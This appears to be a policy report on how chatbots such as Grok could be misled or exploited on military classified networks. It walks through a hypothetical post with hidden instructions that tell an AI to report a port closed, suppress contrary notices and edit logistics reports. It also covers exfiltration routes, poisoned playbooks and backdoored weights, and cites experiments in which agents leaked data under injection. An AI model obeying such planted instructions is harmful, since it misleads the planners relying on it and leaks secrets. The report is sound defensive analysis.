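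A second fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it real several times, citing accurate reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek about strikes on Israel, which made the video more believable. A careful attacker would exploit this by inventing a detail about a real attack rather than inventing a whole attack.

Grok also contradicted itself about whether an account named Daily Iran Military, which had a paid blue tick, belonged to the Iranian armed forces. It did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

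Grok also made an error that month on the kind of question a military analyst might ask. It and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, wrongly confirmed that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran, according to NewsGuard findings reported in The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict*.

Newer versions of Grok had similar problems during the 2026 Iran war. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes replies that gave the wrong time or place for footage, confused real images with AI-generated ones, or changed with the language of the question. ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. The review collects examples and gives no error rate.

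ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a more encouraging later count. Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own service, three times on February 27, the day before the war began, then 147 times on February 28 and 214 times on March 1. By the ceasefire on April 8, it had done so 560 times, in 17 languages. Grok's search could evidently find a specialist source within hours. But ASL19 counted only replies that named Factnameh, so the count does not measure how many others missed it. A published correction also does not guarantee a correct answer. In August 2026, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots gave them misinformation about false claims both before and after Full Fact had written about those claims.

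### The false claims about Sherrod Brown

A week before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a fake newscast on X accused Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexually assaulting four former staff members. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that an account called X_Global_tv posted the video at 6:58 p.m. UTC on October 26, and that another account posted it more than seven and a half hours later without any sign that the story was false. The video opened with real footage of a Cleveland news anchor and then switched to an AI-generated voice. One former intern whose picture it used told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

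In an October 27 report quoted by Lead Stories, NewsGuard attributed the video to Storm-1516 because of its format and how it spread. This evidence is circumstantial, but Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, reached the same view separately. He found that accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 content. X removed the first posts and suspended the users who posted them, but copies were still online on October 27, some with hundreds of shares.

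When the journalist Craig Unger asked Grok about the accusations, it correctly called them a Russian fabrication. Unger (2026), in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, nevertheless accuses Grok of promoting the lies. His evidence is that X spread them and Grok corrected them only when asked, which is more a criticism of X than of Grok's answers. He also reports that four posts making the accusation had over 3 million views, while two posts debunking it had about 5,000. Those numbers came from Grok, so they need checking. If they are roughly right, Grok answered correctly even though the false posts had far more views than the posts debunking them.

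Unger's exchange is a single test, and he seems to have run it after NewsGuard had exposed the video. Asking Grok the question on the evening of October 26, when the accusation was a few hours old, would have been a more useful test, but nobody appears to have published one.

Lead Stories compared the footage with the real broadcast and ran the sound through a detector, which rated it 88.4% likely to contain AI-generated speech. A classified archive could make such a fake harder to catch if it kept only the text of posts, because it would contain the accusation without the video needed for these checks.

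### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state propaganda in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard argued that the network's operators were trying to influence AI systems more than human readers. Part of the evidence is a remark made in Moscow that January by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive with asylum in Russia. He said that spreading Russia's own version of events could "actually change worldwide AI" (quoted in The Daily Declaration, 2025).

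Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a much less alarming result in the Harvard Misinformation Review. In their tests, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites linked to the Kremlin, often with a warning that the material was disputed. They attributed these answers mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. On this view, a chatbot repeats a Pravda site when it finds no better source, and however much those sites publish, they won't change its answers on subjects that reputable outlets cover well.

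The rates differ partly because the two teams asked different questions, and a tester can raise the rate by choosing obscure claims or lower it by choosing famous ones. The two explanations partly overlap. A search is more likely to return propaganda when there are many false pages or few good ones, and NewsGuard stressed the former while the Harvard study stressed the latter. They disagree about well-covered subjects, where the Harvard study's account seems more convincing because each new good source makes the good sources harder to outnumber. But state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, according to Lawfare, so a model may count some of the false pages as good ones.

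If data voids are the main problem, intelligence analysts have much more reason to worry than people asking about a US election, because analysts often ask about obscure places or events that are an hour old.

Results from 2026 fit this reading fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly disputed false narratives from foreign governments in tests by NPR and NewsGuard. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse but still rejected the falsehoods more often than not. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January, including Grok, on ten false claims about topics in the news. Together, the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Claims in the news are often newer than established propaganda themes, so fewer corrections may have existed, but ten claims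 are too few to prove that this caused the difference between the two results.

The risk also varies by language. In another NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the dominance of state-sponsored content in Mandarin media. When a state publishes propaganda and also censors its critics, a search finds many copies of the state's claims and little that contradicts them. An analyst who searches in the local language, which is normally good practice, may therefore be drawing on less reliable sources.

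### Why an agency would still want the feed

Public posts can be valuable intelligence, and they are sometimes the first to arrive. On February 28, 2026, during the opening US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. ASL19 puts the dead at 160 children and five staff. Within hours, Factnameh had begun checking videos and photographs posted online, and it traced key footage to the school. Other news outlets later relied on its findings. Such footage can help a commander who needs to know what a missile hit.

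Some false posts about Minab used unrelated material to argue that a misfired Iranian missile had struck the school. Others claimed that the genuine footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. A chatbot set to distrust everything on X might have dismissed real evidence of a strike on children, which would also be a serious intelligence failure.

Intelligence analysts already deal with deception, such as informants who lie for money and armies that build dummy tanks, so they learn to judge a source's reliability separately from the likelihood of what it reports. A lie can be useful once they recognise it, because it shows what an adversary wants people to believe. Analysts can already read X without a chatbot, and some will be fooled by false posts. Given NPR's results, a good model might reject familiar propaganda more reliably than a tired officer would, but no public study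 has compared the two.

A model's summary can, however, omit the clues an analyst would use. Somebody reading the posts directly might notice that six accounts were opened in the same week, share an odd phrase, or have never mentioned the town before. The summary might include only that "multiple accounts report damage near the north gate". A model could check for these patterns itself, across far more accounts than a person could, but only if the operator supplies the account histories and asks it to. Linvill needed such histories to connect the Brown video to earlier campaigns.

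Checking the summary by hand soon uses up the time it was meant to save. At ten seconds a post, reading 5,000 posts would take nearly 14 hours. If 50 of those posts are planted and the analyst reads a random 50 instead, the chance of seeing at least one planted post is about 40%. But a single planted post may look normal, and the chance of seeing at least two, the minimum for noticing a shared phrase, is only about 9%. Links from each claim to the posts behind it would make the search much shorter, but they wouldn't help the analyst find a genuine post that contradicted the claim and that the summary had left out.

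## What could an attacker achieve inside a classified network?

An attacker whose post reaches a chatbot on a classified network could try to corrupt its work, extract secrets through it, or make it useless. Corrupting its work is the most realistic aim because nothing has to leave the network. Extracting secrets requires a route out, and a well-isolated network has few. Making the chatbot useless is fairly easy, but users tend to notice.

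No successful attack of this kind on a classified network appears to be publicly known. That is weak evidence of safety, because a military would have good reasons to hide an attack and might never notice one that changed only the emphasis of a summary. Analysts noticed Agent.btz in 2008, but no detailed official account appeared until 2010. Any estimate of the harm therefore rests on experiments with commercial models and on the general design of such networks.

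Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit who co-founded a security company, told Defense News that a successful injection is "like having a spy in your ranks", able to delete records or bias decisions. An Army tool restricts which data a model can reach, and Caspi compared an injected chatbot under those restrictions to an insider stuck in one room, unable to carry anything out. The restrictions limit theft, but they do less to protect the chatbot's users from bad advice.

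### A false post about a port

Suppose a ship carrying ammunition is due at a small allied port on Thursday. On Monday, an attacker posts on X that a sunken dredger will block the port's only channel until the weekend. The post also contains instructions, written in invisible characters, for any AI system that reads it to report the closure as confirmed, leave out reports that the port is open, and mark the port as closed in any document it is editing. The attacker wants the ship to divert to a port two days further away.

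Suppose also that the post has reached an archive on the classified network. It could have arrived through a one-way copy of the feed, though no public document shows that such a copy exists, or inside a file that an analyst transferred there.

The simplest target is a chatbot that can only write answers, using what a search of the archive returns. The attack works only if five conditions hold: a planner asks about the port before Thursday, the search returns the post, the model treats the claim as true or follows the instruction, the planner accepts the answer, and no phone call to the port or satellite image corrects it in time. If each condition independently had a 50% chance, the attack would work about 3% of the time. These odds are invented, but they show that an attack can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely. A state could still find 3% attractive, because posting takes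 little effort and there are many ports.

The false claim can mislead the planner on its own, and the hidden instruction can also suppress evidence against it. If the model ignores the instruction, it may still mention the closure, perhaps next to a notice from the harbour authority that the port is open. If it follows the instruction, it leaves the notice out, and the planner can't tell from the summary that the sources conflict. The instruction could also slant the summary less conspicuously, for instance by turning "one account says the channel is blocked" into "the channel is blocked".

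Now suppose the model is an agent that can edit a logistics report read by several headquarters each morning. An officer asks it to update the report using the overnight material and doesn't mention the port. The agent reads the post and changes the port's status to closed. It might also delete a warning that the alternative port has no crane suitable for ammunition.

The attacker no longer needs the planner to use a chatbot, but more steps in the software have to work. The agent needs permission to change that entry and has to change it as the attacker intended. The edit must also go through without being held for approval, and without anyone checking the change history to ask where the new status came from. A shared report reaches more people who might act on the error, but also more people who might know that the port is open.

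In a group of agents, one might read the posts and write a digest, a second hand out tasks, a third calculate routes, and a fourth draft orders for the ship. For the attack to succeed, the first agent must pass on the closure in a form that the second will act on, each later agent must have the authority to do its part, and no agent or person can be in a position to check the closure against an independent source, such as the port's own schedule. Each extra agent is another chance to stop the attack, but the later agents see only the digest, so they have less evidence that anything is wrong.

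*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested how one injected instruction passes through a group of AI agents. In the test office system, a coordinating model delegated work to a database agent and an email agent. The researchers planted an instruction in the public part of a staff database, and a user with access to private records then asked an ordinary question. If the attack worked, the database agent read the instruction, fetched employees' social security numbers, and returned a message that led the coordinator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

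With Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, the attack never worked. When Claude Sonnet 4 was only the coordinator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, it worked about once in every 6 to 16 requests, because GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the stronger model. When the models swapped roles, the attack worked at most once in 84 requests. An agency that uses its best model as the coordinator may therefore gain little protection if a weaker one still reads the posts. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably resist the attack better.

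### Wrong entries in targeting data

A false entry in a targeting system could kill people. Maven, the targeting platform that the Pentagon says now uses Grok, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a shared picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how that unit should attack, so an error in the shared picture could affect both. The published list of inputs does not name social media, but "other sources" could include it.

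The missile strike on the girls' school in Minab in February 2026 shows that a wrong database entry can lead to a strike on civilians even without an attacker. No published account suggests that anyone tampered with the data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

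Accounts differ on whether software should have caught the error. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. But CNN reported that databases did contain warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them to move faster. Both accounts could be true if the system flagged many entries as old but nothing singled out the school.

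*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. It puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, which is somewhat lower than ASL19's count.

Minab is only partly comparable to a deliberate attack, because the entry was apparently correct when it was made, whereas an attacker would have to get a false one past the initial checks. But the case does show that a wrong entry can stay in an authoritative database for years while another system holds the correct information.

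### Getting secrets out

On an isolated network, the email in Naik and colleagues' experiment would never have reached the attacker. To get secrets out, an attacker has to use something that already crosses the boundary.

An attacker could get information out if the agent has a tool that moves files between networks. Suppose the agent in the port example can submit finished reports for transfer to an unclassified network, and the hidden instruction tells it to include the ship's new destination. The attack works only if the agent obeys, the cross-domain solution lets the report through, and the attacker can read it where it arrives, perhaps through a hacked email account. A keyword filter might catch the ship's name but miss "the delayed delivery will now arrive further north".

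Naik and colleagues ran a version of their test that resembles this leak. The system had no email agent, and the injected instruction was to copy private records into the public part of the database. Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted every email attack, complied with between 1 in 500 and 1 in 78 requests when it coordinated the database agent. The team suggests that the model's safety training may have covered suspicious emails better than copying. Moving text between internal tables looks routine, and moving a sentence from a Secret report into an unclassified one might look routine too.

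People also move information to lower classification levels themselves. An officer might ask the chatbot to turn a Secret report into an unclassified version for an ally or the press, and an injected instruction could make the model keep a detail it should have removed. The attack works only if the officer misses the detail and the attacker sees the released text and recognises what it reveals. An attacker could not rely on this, since somebody else decides what to release and when. The model could make the same mistake without any attack.

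Search queries can disclose information even if every post is honest and the model works perfectly. The company running the search learns fairly little from a single query about a port, but it can learn a lot from a surge in such queries. Suppose a surge occurs on half of the days before a military operation and on 1% of other days. Seeing a surge then multiplies the odds of an operation by 50, which would raise a 0.5% chance to about 20%. The observer could be an employee of the search company or a spy who has broken into its logs, and neither would need to read any secret documents.

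An outsider without access to the logs might still learn what users are asking about. If a post links to the attacker's own website and the chatbot's software opens the link, the site records the time of the visit and the visitor's network address. The attacker could publish a different link for each port and see which one gets a visit. This would work only if the software opened links directly and its network address identified who was asking.

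The model may also put more into a query than the user intended. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models the routine task of preparing a product offer, along with a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A planted note claimed, with varying degrees of pressure, that the offer tool needed those details. The models included protected details in their requests to the tool in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model. They did so in 40 of the 90 sessions where an explicit policy restricted the details.

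The experiment used fictional customers, and its requests never left the researchers' computer. But a search query is also a request to a tool, so a chatbot that knows about the ammunition ship could search for "can the port unload ammunition on Thursday" when the planner had asked only whether the port was open. The experiment did not test search queries or military material, so how often this would happen is unknown.

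A local copy of X keeps analysts' queries inside the classified network, but if the unclassified collector requests only posts about certain places, its requests reveal which places interest the agency. Collecting the whole feed would avoid that, but the agency would have to inspect and store far more data.

### Refusals and useless output

An attacker could disrupt the chatbot without making it give a particular wrong answer. The hidden instruction in the port example could tell the model to refuse all questions about the port or to fill its answer with nonsense. A post could also contain text that triggers the model's safety rules, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, in the hope that the model refuses to process anything retrieved with it.

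Attacks with another purpose can also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. In one version of Naik and colleagues' test, an injected instruction meant to steal data cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on ordinary questions from 98% to about 65%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell only from 100% to 95%. The scoring looked for exact words, so it may have marked some usable answers as wrong.

Disruption could backfire in the port example. A planner who gets nonsense from the chatbot will probably phone the port and learn that it is open, whereas a confident false answer gives no reason to call. An outage would do more damage when nobody had time to use another method, such as in the first hour of an attack, or if a unit depended on the chatbot and no longer practised working without it. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task can also use up computing power that other users need.

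### After the post is gone

Deleting the post from X and the classified archive does not change what people and software have already made from it. The unclassified version of Grok on GenAI.mil has persistent projects and reusable playbooks. No public document shows whether the classified version has them too, but any system with similar features could preserve the false closure after the post is deleted.

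A project can load the same files into the model's context each time somebody opens it. If the planner saved the chatbot's answer there on Monday, the model may read it on Wednesday as background material. An agent with its own memory could retain the answer without the planner saving anything. It might note briefly that the port is closed but leave out that the closure was supposed to end at the weekend.

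A corrupted playbook could be worse because it holds instructions. Suppose an officer likes Monday's summary and asks the chatbot to write a playbook for repeating the task. The model, still influenced by the post, includes a step to ignore notices from harbour authorities. When another officer runs the playbook next month, that step arrives as part of an authorised user's request, so training the model to reject instructions in retrieved text would not cover it. The attack would work only if the first officer saved the playbook without reading it closely. No published experiment has tested it on a government system.

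Official reports can create the same false agreement as copied posts. If three other documents repeat the closure claim from Monday's logistics report, an analyst who checks the chatbot's answer on Wednesday would find four government sources. The analyst would have to trace each one back to find that they all rely on the same post.

A false claim that a port's channel is blocked stops doing much damage once ships are visibly using the port, because few people will still believe it. A patient attacker would do better with a false claim that doesn't expire, such as one about who owns a shipping company or which building houses a headquarters. Replacing the model doesn't remove the claim, because the new model will read the same memory and documents.

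### Would a person catch the error?

The usual safeguard against these risks is to have a person check the output before acting on it. That person may rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

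After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may make people more willing to defer to it, which is a concern for a military that has just given chatbots to more than a million staff. These percentages are not error rates, because switching was the right choice when the advice was right.

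*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of the trials examined and the public in 9.0%, but those trials include ones in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate, using a statistical model, that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

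This is encouraging for the military, and the researchers think training may explain it, though they did not test the cause. But even when each person is unlikely to follow wrong advice, someone still may if many people see it. If 20 cadets independently received the same wrong advice, the chance that at least one followed it would be about 82%. In the port example, this would matter only if that cadet could divert the ship, and the others might raise the alarm.

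The experiment's task was also easier in some important ways than checking a chatbot's summary. Participants had seen the aircraft and given their own answer before the advice arrived, and the analysis of errors covered only rounds in which they could verify the answer by eye. A planner who asks about the port doesn't know the answer and may never see the posts behind it. The experiment could not measure what happens when a system leaves out a warning. Neither study used a language model. A model's fluent explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing, or it might give a careful reader more to question.

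Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people over-relied on automated systems more when the systems were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. People may therefore be less careful with a chatbot that has been right about ports for six months, which could make it more useful to an attacker than one that often makes mistakes.

Telling staff to distrust the machine is also risky, because they may reject correct advice. Both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials examined, far more often than they accepted wrong advice, although some may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme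 stress. An attacker who made a chatbot repeatedly raise false alarms might get officers to ignore a real one.

Checking also takes time, which commanders often use AI to save. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each proposed target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, argued in the same article that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. For the port, checking would mean asking on Friday whether the channel had ever been blocked. If nobody asks, the attacker can use the same account again.

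## How does the choice of host change the exposure?

Whoever runs the computers a chatbot runs on can change its instructions, decide what it searches, and repair it. A government can leave this work to the vendor, do it all itself, or share it. More isolated hosting keeps live posts away from the model, but the weights still come from the vendor and repairs take longer.

### Five ways to host a chatbot

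Hosting the chatbot in the vendor's own data centre is the easiest option to set up. Government staff use it through a website, while the vendor holds the weights, writes the system prompt, runs the search and keeps the logs. The vendor can change any of these without telling the customer. When Rehberger tested the public version of Grok in late 2024, its system prompt changed frequently. At one point xAI added a sentence about the current and future US presidents, and around Thanksgiving it added the date of the holiday. These edits look harmless, but they show that an agency could find itself using a different chatbot from the one it approved within days.

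A chatbot with live search still reads the open internet when it is hosted in a government cloud region at IL5. The War Department launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. It presented the model as grounded in Google Search, so that the model could check its answers against web pages. Google's ranking determines which pages the model reads, and any of them could contain a false claim or a hidden instruction.

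Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the military version of ChatGPT on the same platform keeps data within its environment and does not use it for training. The article mentions no such promise for Grok. Live search would make it hard to keep all data within the environment anyway, because at least the query has to leave it.

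A classified cloud region can run imported weights without a live feed. In an early example, reported by Bloomberg in May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. The model could read users' files but could not learn from them, because Microsoft wanted to keep it from absorbing secrets. Fixed weights also kept out anything people posted online after training ended, unless a user supplied it.

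A one-way copy of X would give the classified model recent posts without letting queries out. No public document describes such a system. The government's operator would run the search index, but X would still supply the posts and could drop some before they reached the collector.

The most isolated option is a machine on government premises with no network connection. Staff bring in the weights and every later change on a disc or drive. An agency with enough hardware could run one old model, Grok-1, without xAI's help, because SpaceXAI lists it as an open release on GitHub. Grok-1 is far behind current models.

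The table shows who would normally control each part. A contract could change almost any entry.

| Host | Weights | System prompt | Search index | Updates | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's data centre | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or its search supplier | Vendor, at any time | Vendor |
| Government cloud region at IL5 with live search | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor and department | Outside search company | Vendor, within the department's rules | Department and cloud company; the search company sees queries |
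| Classified cloud region, no feed | Cloud company or contractor holds the installed copy | Operator, unless the contract leaves it to the vendor | Operator; local files only | Vendor supplies them, government approves them | Operator, and any cleared vendor staff |
| Classified cloud region with a one-way copy of X | Same | Same | Operator, using posts that X supplies | Same for the model; posts arrive constantly | Same |
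| Disconnected machine | Government holds the installed copy | Government | Government; local files only | Government, by hand | Government |

Holding the weights gives a government less control than holding most other things, because it can't read the file to find out what the vendor trained the model to do. It can still decide when to install or remove the file and stop anyone else from altering it.

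### What isolation blocks, and what it delays

The next table compares the attacks that remain. The repair times are rough estimates for a faulty model, not measurements.

| Host | Poisoned training data | Instructions or lies in live posts | Posts inside files that users add | Ways for secrets to get out | Time to replace a faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Web requests, queries, the vendor's own systems | Hours |
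| Government cloud region at IL5 with live search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Queries and any web requests the region allows | Days |
| Classified cloud region, no feed | Yes | No | Yes | Approved transfers and people | Weeks to months |
| Classified cloud region with a one-way copy of X | Yes | Yes, after a short delay | Yes | Approved transfers, people, and the collector's choice of posts | Weeks to months |
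| Disconnected machine | Yes | No | Yes | Discs, printouts and people | Months |

Poisoned training data is a risk on every host, because its effects are already in the model's weights when the model is installed. Isolating the host from the internet disables only the backdoors that need a connection.

The one-way copy still protects confidentiality, but it removes much of the classified region's other protection because attackers can again put chosen words in front of the model within minutes or hours. An agency that mainly fears leaks might consider this a good trade-off, but one whose officers act on the chatbot's answers has more reason to hesitate.

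Isolation also affects how long a known fault lasts. If *D* is the time until somebody notices the fault, *F* the time the vendor takes to fix it and *I* the time to approve and install the fix, users are exposed for

*D* + *F* + *I*.

In July 2025, the fault behind Grok's antisemitic replies on X lasted 16 hours, because xAI ran the service and could change it directly. If the same fault appeared on a classified network, and an analyst noticed it in a day, xAI fixed it in a week and approval of the fix took three months, users would have the faulty version for about 98 days. Switching it off sooner would leave them without the chatbot.

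*D* may also grow on a classified network, because far fewer people use the model, they can't discuss its answers on the internet, and the engineers who know it best may not have clearance to read the logs. When a vendor serves millions of people, it gets complaints quickly, and its engineers can compare thousands of odd answers.

Slow installation leaves users on old versions even when nothing has gone wrong. If a classified operator installs a new model twice a year and approval takes three months, the installed model will be six months old on average. That is four or five versions behind at xAI's recent pace of a release every five or six weeks. If newer versions resist injected instructions better than older ones, as recent Claude models do, classified users will get that improvement after everyone else.

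The one advantage of delay is that members of the public try each new model first, so the government can cancel the installation if one of them finds a backdoor. That wouldn't help with a backdoor whose trigger only military users are likely to type, such as the name of a unit.

An operator can make some changes faster than others. It could approve a new system prompt within hours, because a person can read one in a few minutes, and it could remove a false post from a local archive just as quickly. New weights should wait much longer, because they need testing.

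### What a vendor can do after installation

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in court over how much power a vendor keeps once its model is on a government network. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The government argued, in part, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations.

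Anthropic replied in April that after deployment it had no visibility into Claude, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the company said in the 96-page filing that it could not manipulate the model on classified networks. Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive who had earlier overseen government AI deployments at Amazon Web Services, said in a sworn declaration that a third-party contractor manages the air-gapped system, and that Anthropic has no hidden backdoor and no way to push unauthorised updates, according to AIChief.

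These statements come from a litigant, but they are consistent with how an isolated network works. Because the vendor can't see or alter its model, it can't sabotage the model during an operation, but it also can't notice that a planted document is misleading the model or send a fix the same day.

By the July hearing, the government was focusing on what a vendor might do before installation. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the hearing, a Justice Department lawyer argues that the military can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its specifications, but can't do that with a frontier model. The lawyer adds that the Department of War needs the latest models, and that each update gives the vendor another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail, meaning a trained-in limit on what the model will do.

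Judge Rita Lin asked whether that was so different from drones, since any new shipment could contain software that makes the drones self-destruct. The government's lawyer answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than ordinary software. Anthropic's lawyer accepted that frontier models may be more opaque and that their developers have privileged access, but said this was true of every frontier AI company. He also said the government's change of argument was evidence that its original reason had been a pretext.

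The government's one concrete example was weak. A guardrail had stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using Claude for a permitted purpose, but Lin pointed out that the agency was using the commercial model, which came with restrictions. The example still shows that a vendor's training choices can surprise a customer without any hostile intent.

Appeals court judges in a parallel case in Washington had raised a similar worry in May. Judge Gregory Katsas said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). If so, a buyer can learn only a little about a replacement model by testing the installed one.

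Lin ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful. The concern about updates is still reasonable, but it applies to xAI, OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. Testing should expose a guardrail that blocks ordinary military tasks, since users would run into it constantly, but it could easily miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

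OpenAI divided control very differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, describes a cloud-only deployment on classified systems in which the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of protections around the model. These protections include classifiers, which are programs that check what goes in or comes out. OpenAI says it will run and update the classifiers itself, send engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and keep cleared safety researchers involved.

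OpenAI designed the arrangement mainly to enforce its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. For the same reason, it refuses to install models on edge devices, such as computers on drones or vehicles. The arrangement would also help against outside attacks. If attackers found a new way to hide instructions in documents, OpenAI could update a classifier without waiting to retrain the model, and cleared staff could review the affected conversations.

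The drawback is that another group of people can change what the chatbot does. A malicious or careless employee with access to the classifiers could block useful answers or let harmful ones through. OpenAI doesn't say how its updates get onto a classified network, or whether a government official has to approve each one. If every update needs a long approval, much of the speed advantage disappears.

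The government has more independence under the arrangement Anthropic describes, but it needs its own experts to find faults. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the government can use the vendor's experts but depends more on the vendor. The Pentagon's agreement with xAI is secret, so it is unclear which arrangement it resembles.

### Where does the government version of Grok run?

No public document identifies the computers that run Grok for the military. SpaceXSI's sales page offers government customers "controlled environments" with audit logs, access controls and a choice of where to keep their data. The page doesn't specify who reads the logs, who can edit the system prompt or who owns the machines.

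The best guess, though unproven, is that the classified version of Grok runs in a classified cloud region, because the May 2026 agreement covers two grades of cloud service, IL6 and IL7. The Pentagon says Grok works inside Palantir's Maven, so Palantir or its cloud supplier may operate the installed copy. According to Ramasamy, a contractor ran Claude on classified networks in much the same way.

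News coverage of the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines has suggested another location. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* refers to a "Grok model running at Colossus 2", xAI's data centre near Memphis, and connects it with critical military operations. In the quoted passages of its filing, the Justice Department says that cutting the power would threaten AI innovation that supports military operations, and it describes Grok's role on Secret and Top Secret networks, but it doesn't say that the classified model runs at Colossus 2.

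The evidence that xAI uses the site for training is clearer. A 2026 company statement quoted by Willison says that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" and that Anthropic rents computing capacity at both Colossus sites. A commercial data centre with outside tenants would be an odd place for Top Secret work, although a company could build a separate, guarded section for it.

If the installed weights are somewhere else, shutting down Colossus 2 would delay the next version of the military's chatbot but wouldn't switch off the current one. In that case, the threat to current operations is less immediate than some headlines implied.

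A training site can be a weak point for a classified network even if the two are not connected. Anyone who tampered with the training data or the finished weights at Colossus 2 could affect the classified model at its next update. The government's guards and diodes would not prevent this tampering, because it would happen before the weights reached them.

### The model, the platform and the ranking

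Most AI companies that want posts from X have to get them from another company. One company, controlled by Elon Musk, owns both xAI and X, so it can decide how to train Grok, what Grok's system prompt says, which accounts may post on X and how X ranks their posts.

Google's position is fairly similar to X's. It develops Gemini, ranks the web pages that Gemini finds and owns YouTube. But most of its search results come from sites that others run, whereas X both publishes and ranks the posts.

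An outsider, an employee and the owner would have to influence Grok in different ways. For example, search programs commonly rank popular posts higher, so an outsider would have to fake popularity by buying likes and hope that X doesn't notice. An employee with the right access could make popularity count for more, or add a bonus for certain accounts, but would have to get the change past colleagues. The owner can order the same change as company policy.

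Musk has reportedly done something like this. In February 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that X, then called Twitter, had multiplied the ranking scores of his posts by 1,000 after one of them got fewer views than a post by President Biden. That change affected people's feeds and came before Grok existed. If Grok's search favours popular posts, a similar change today could also affect its answers.

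SpaceXAI now publishes code for the algorithm that recommends posts in each user's For You feed on X, on the same GitHub page as Grok's prompts. Outsiders can check the code for special treatment of particular accounts, but they can't confirm that X runs exactly that code. The feed algorithm also doesn't necessarily reveal how Grok's search ranks its results.

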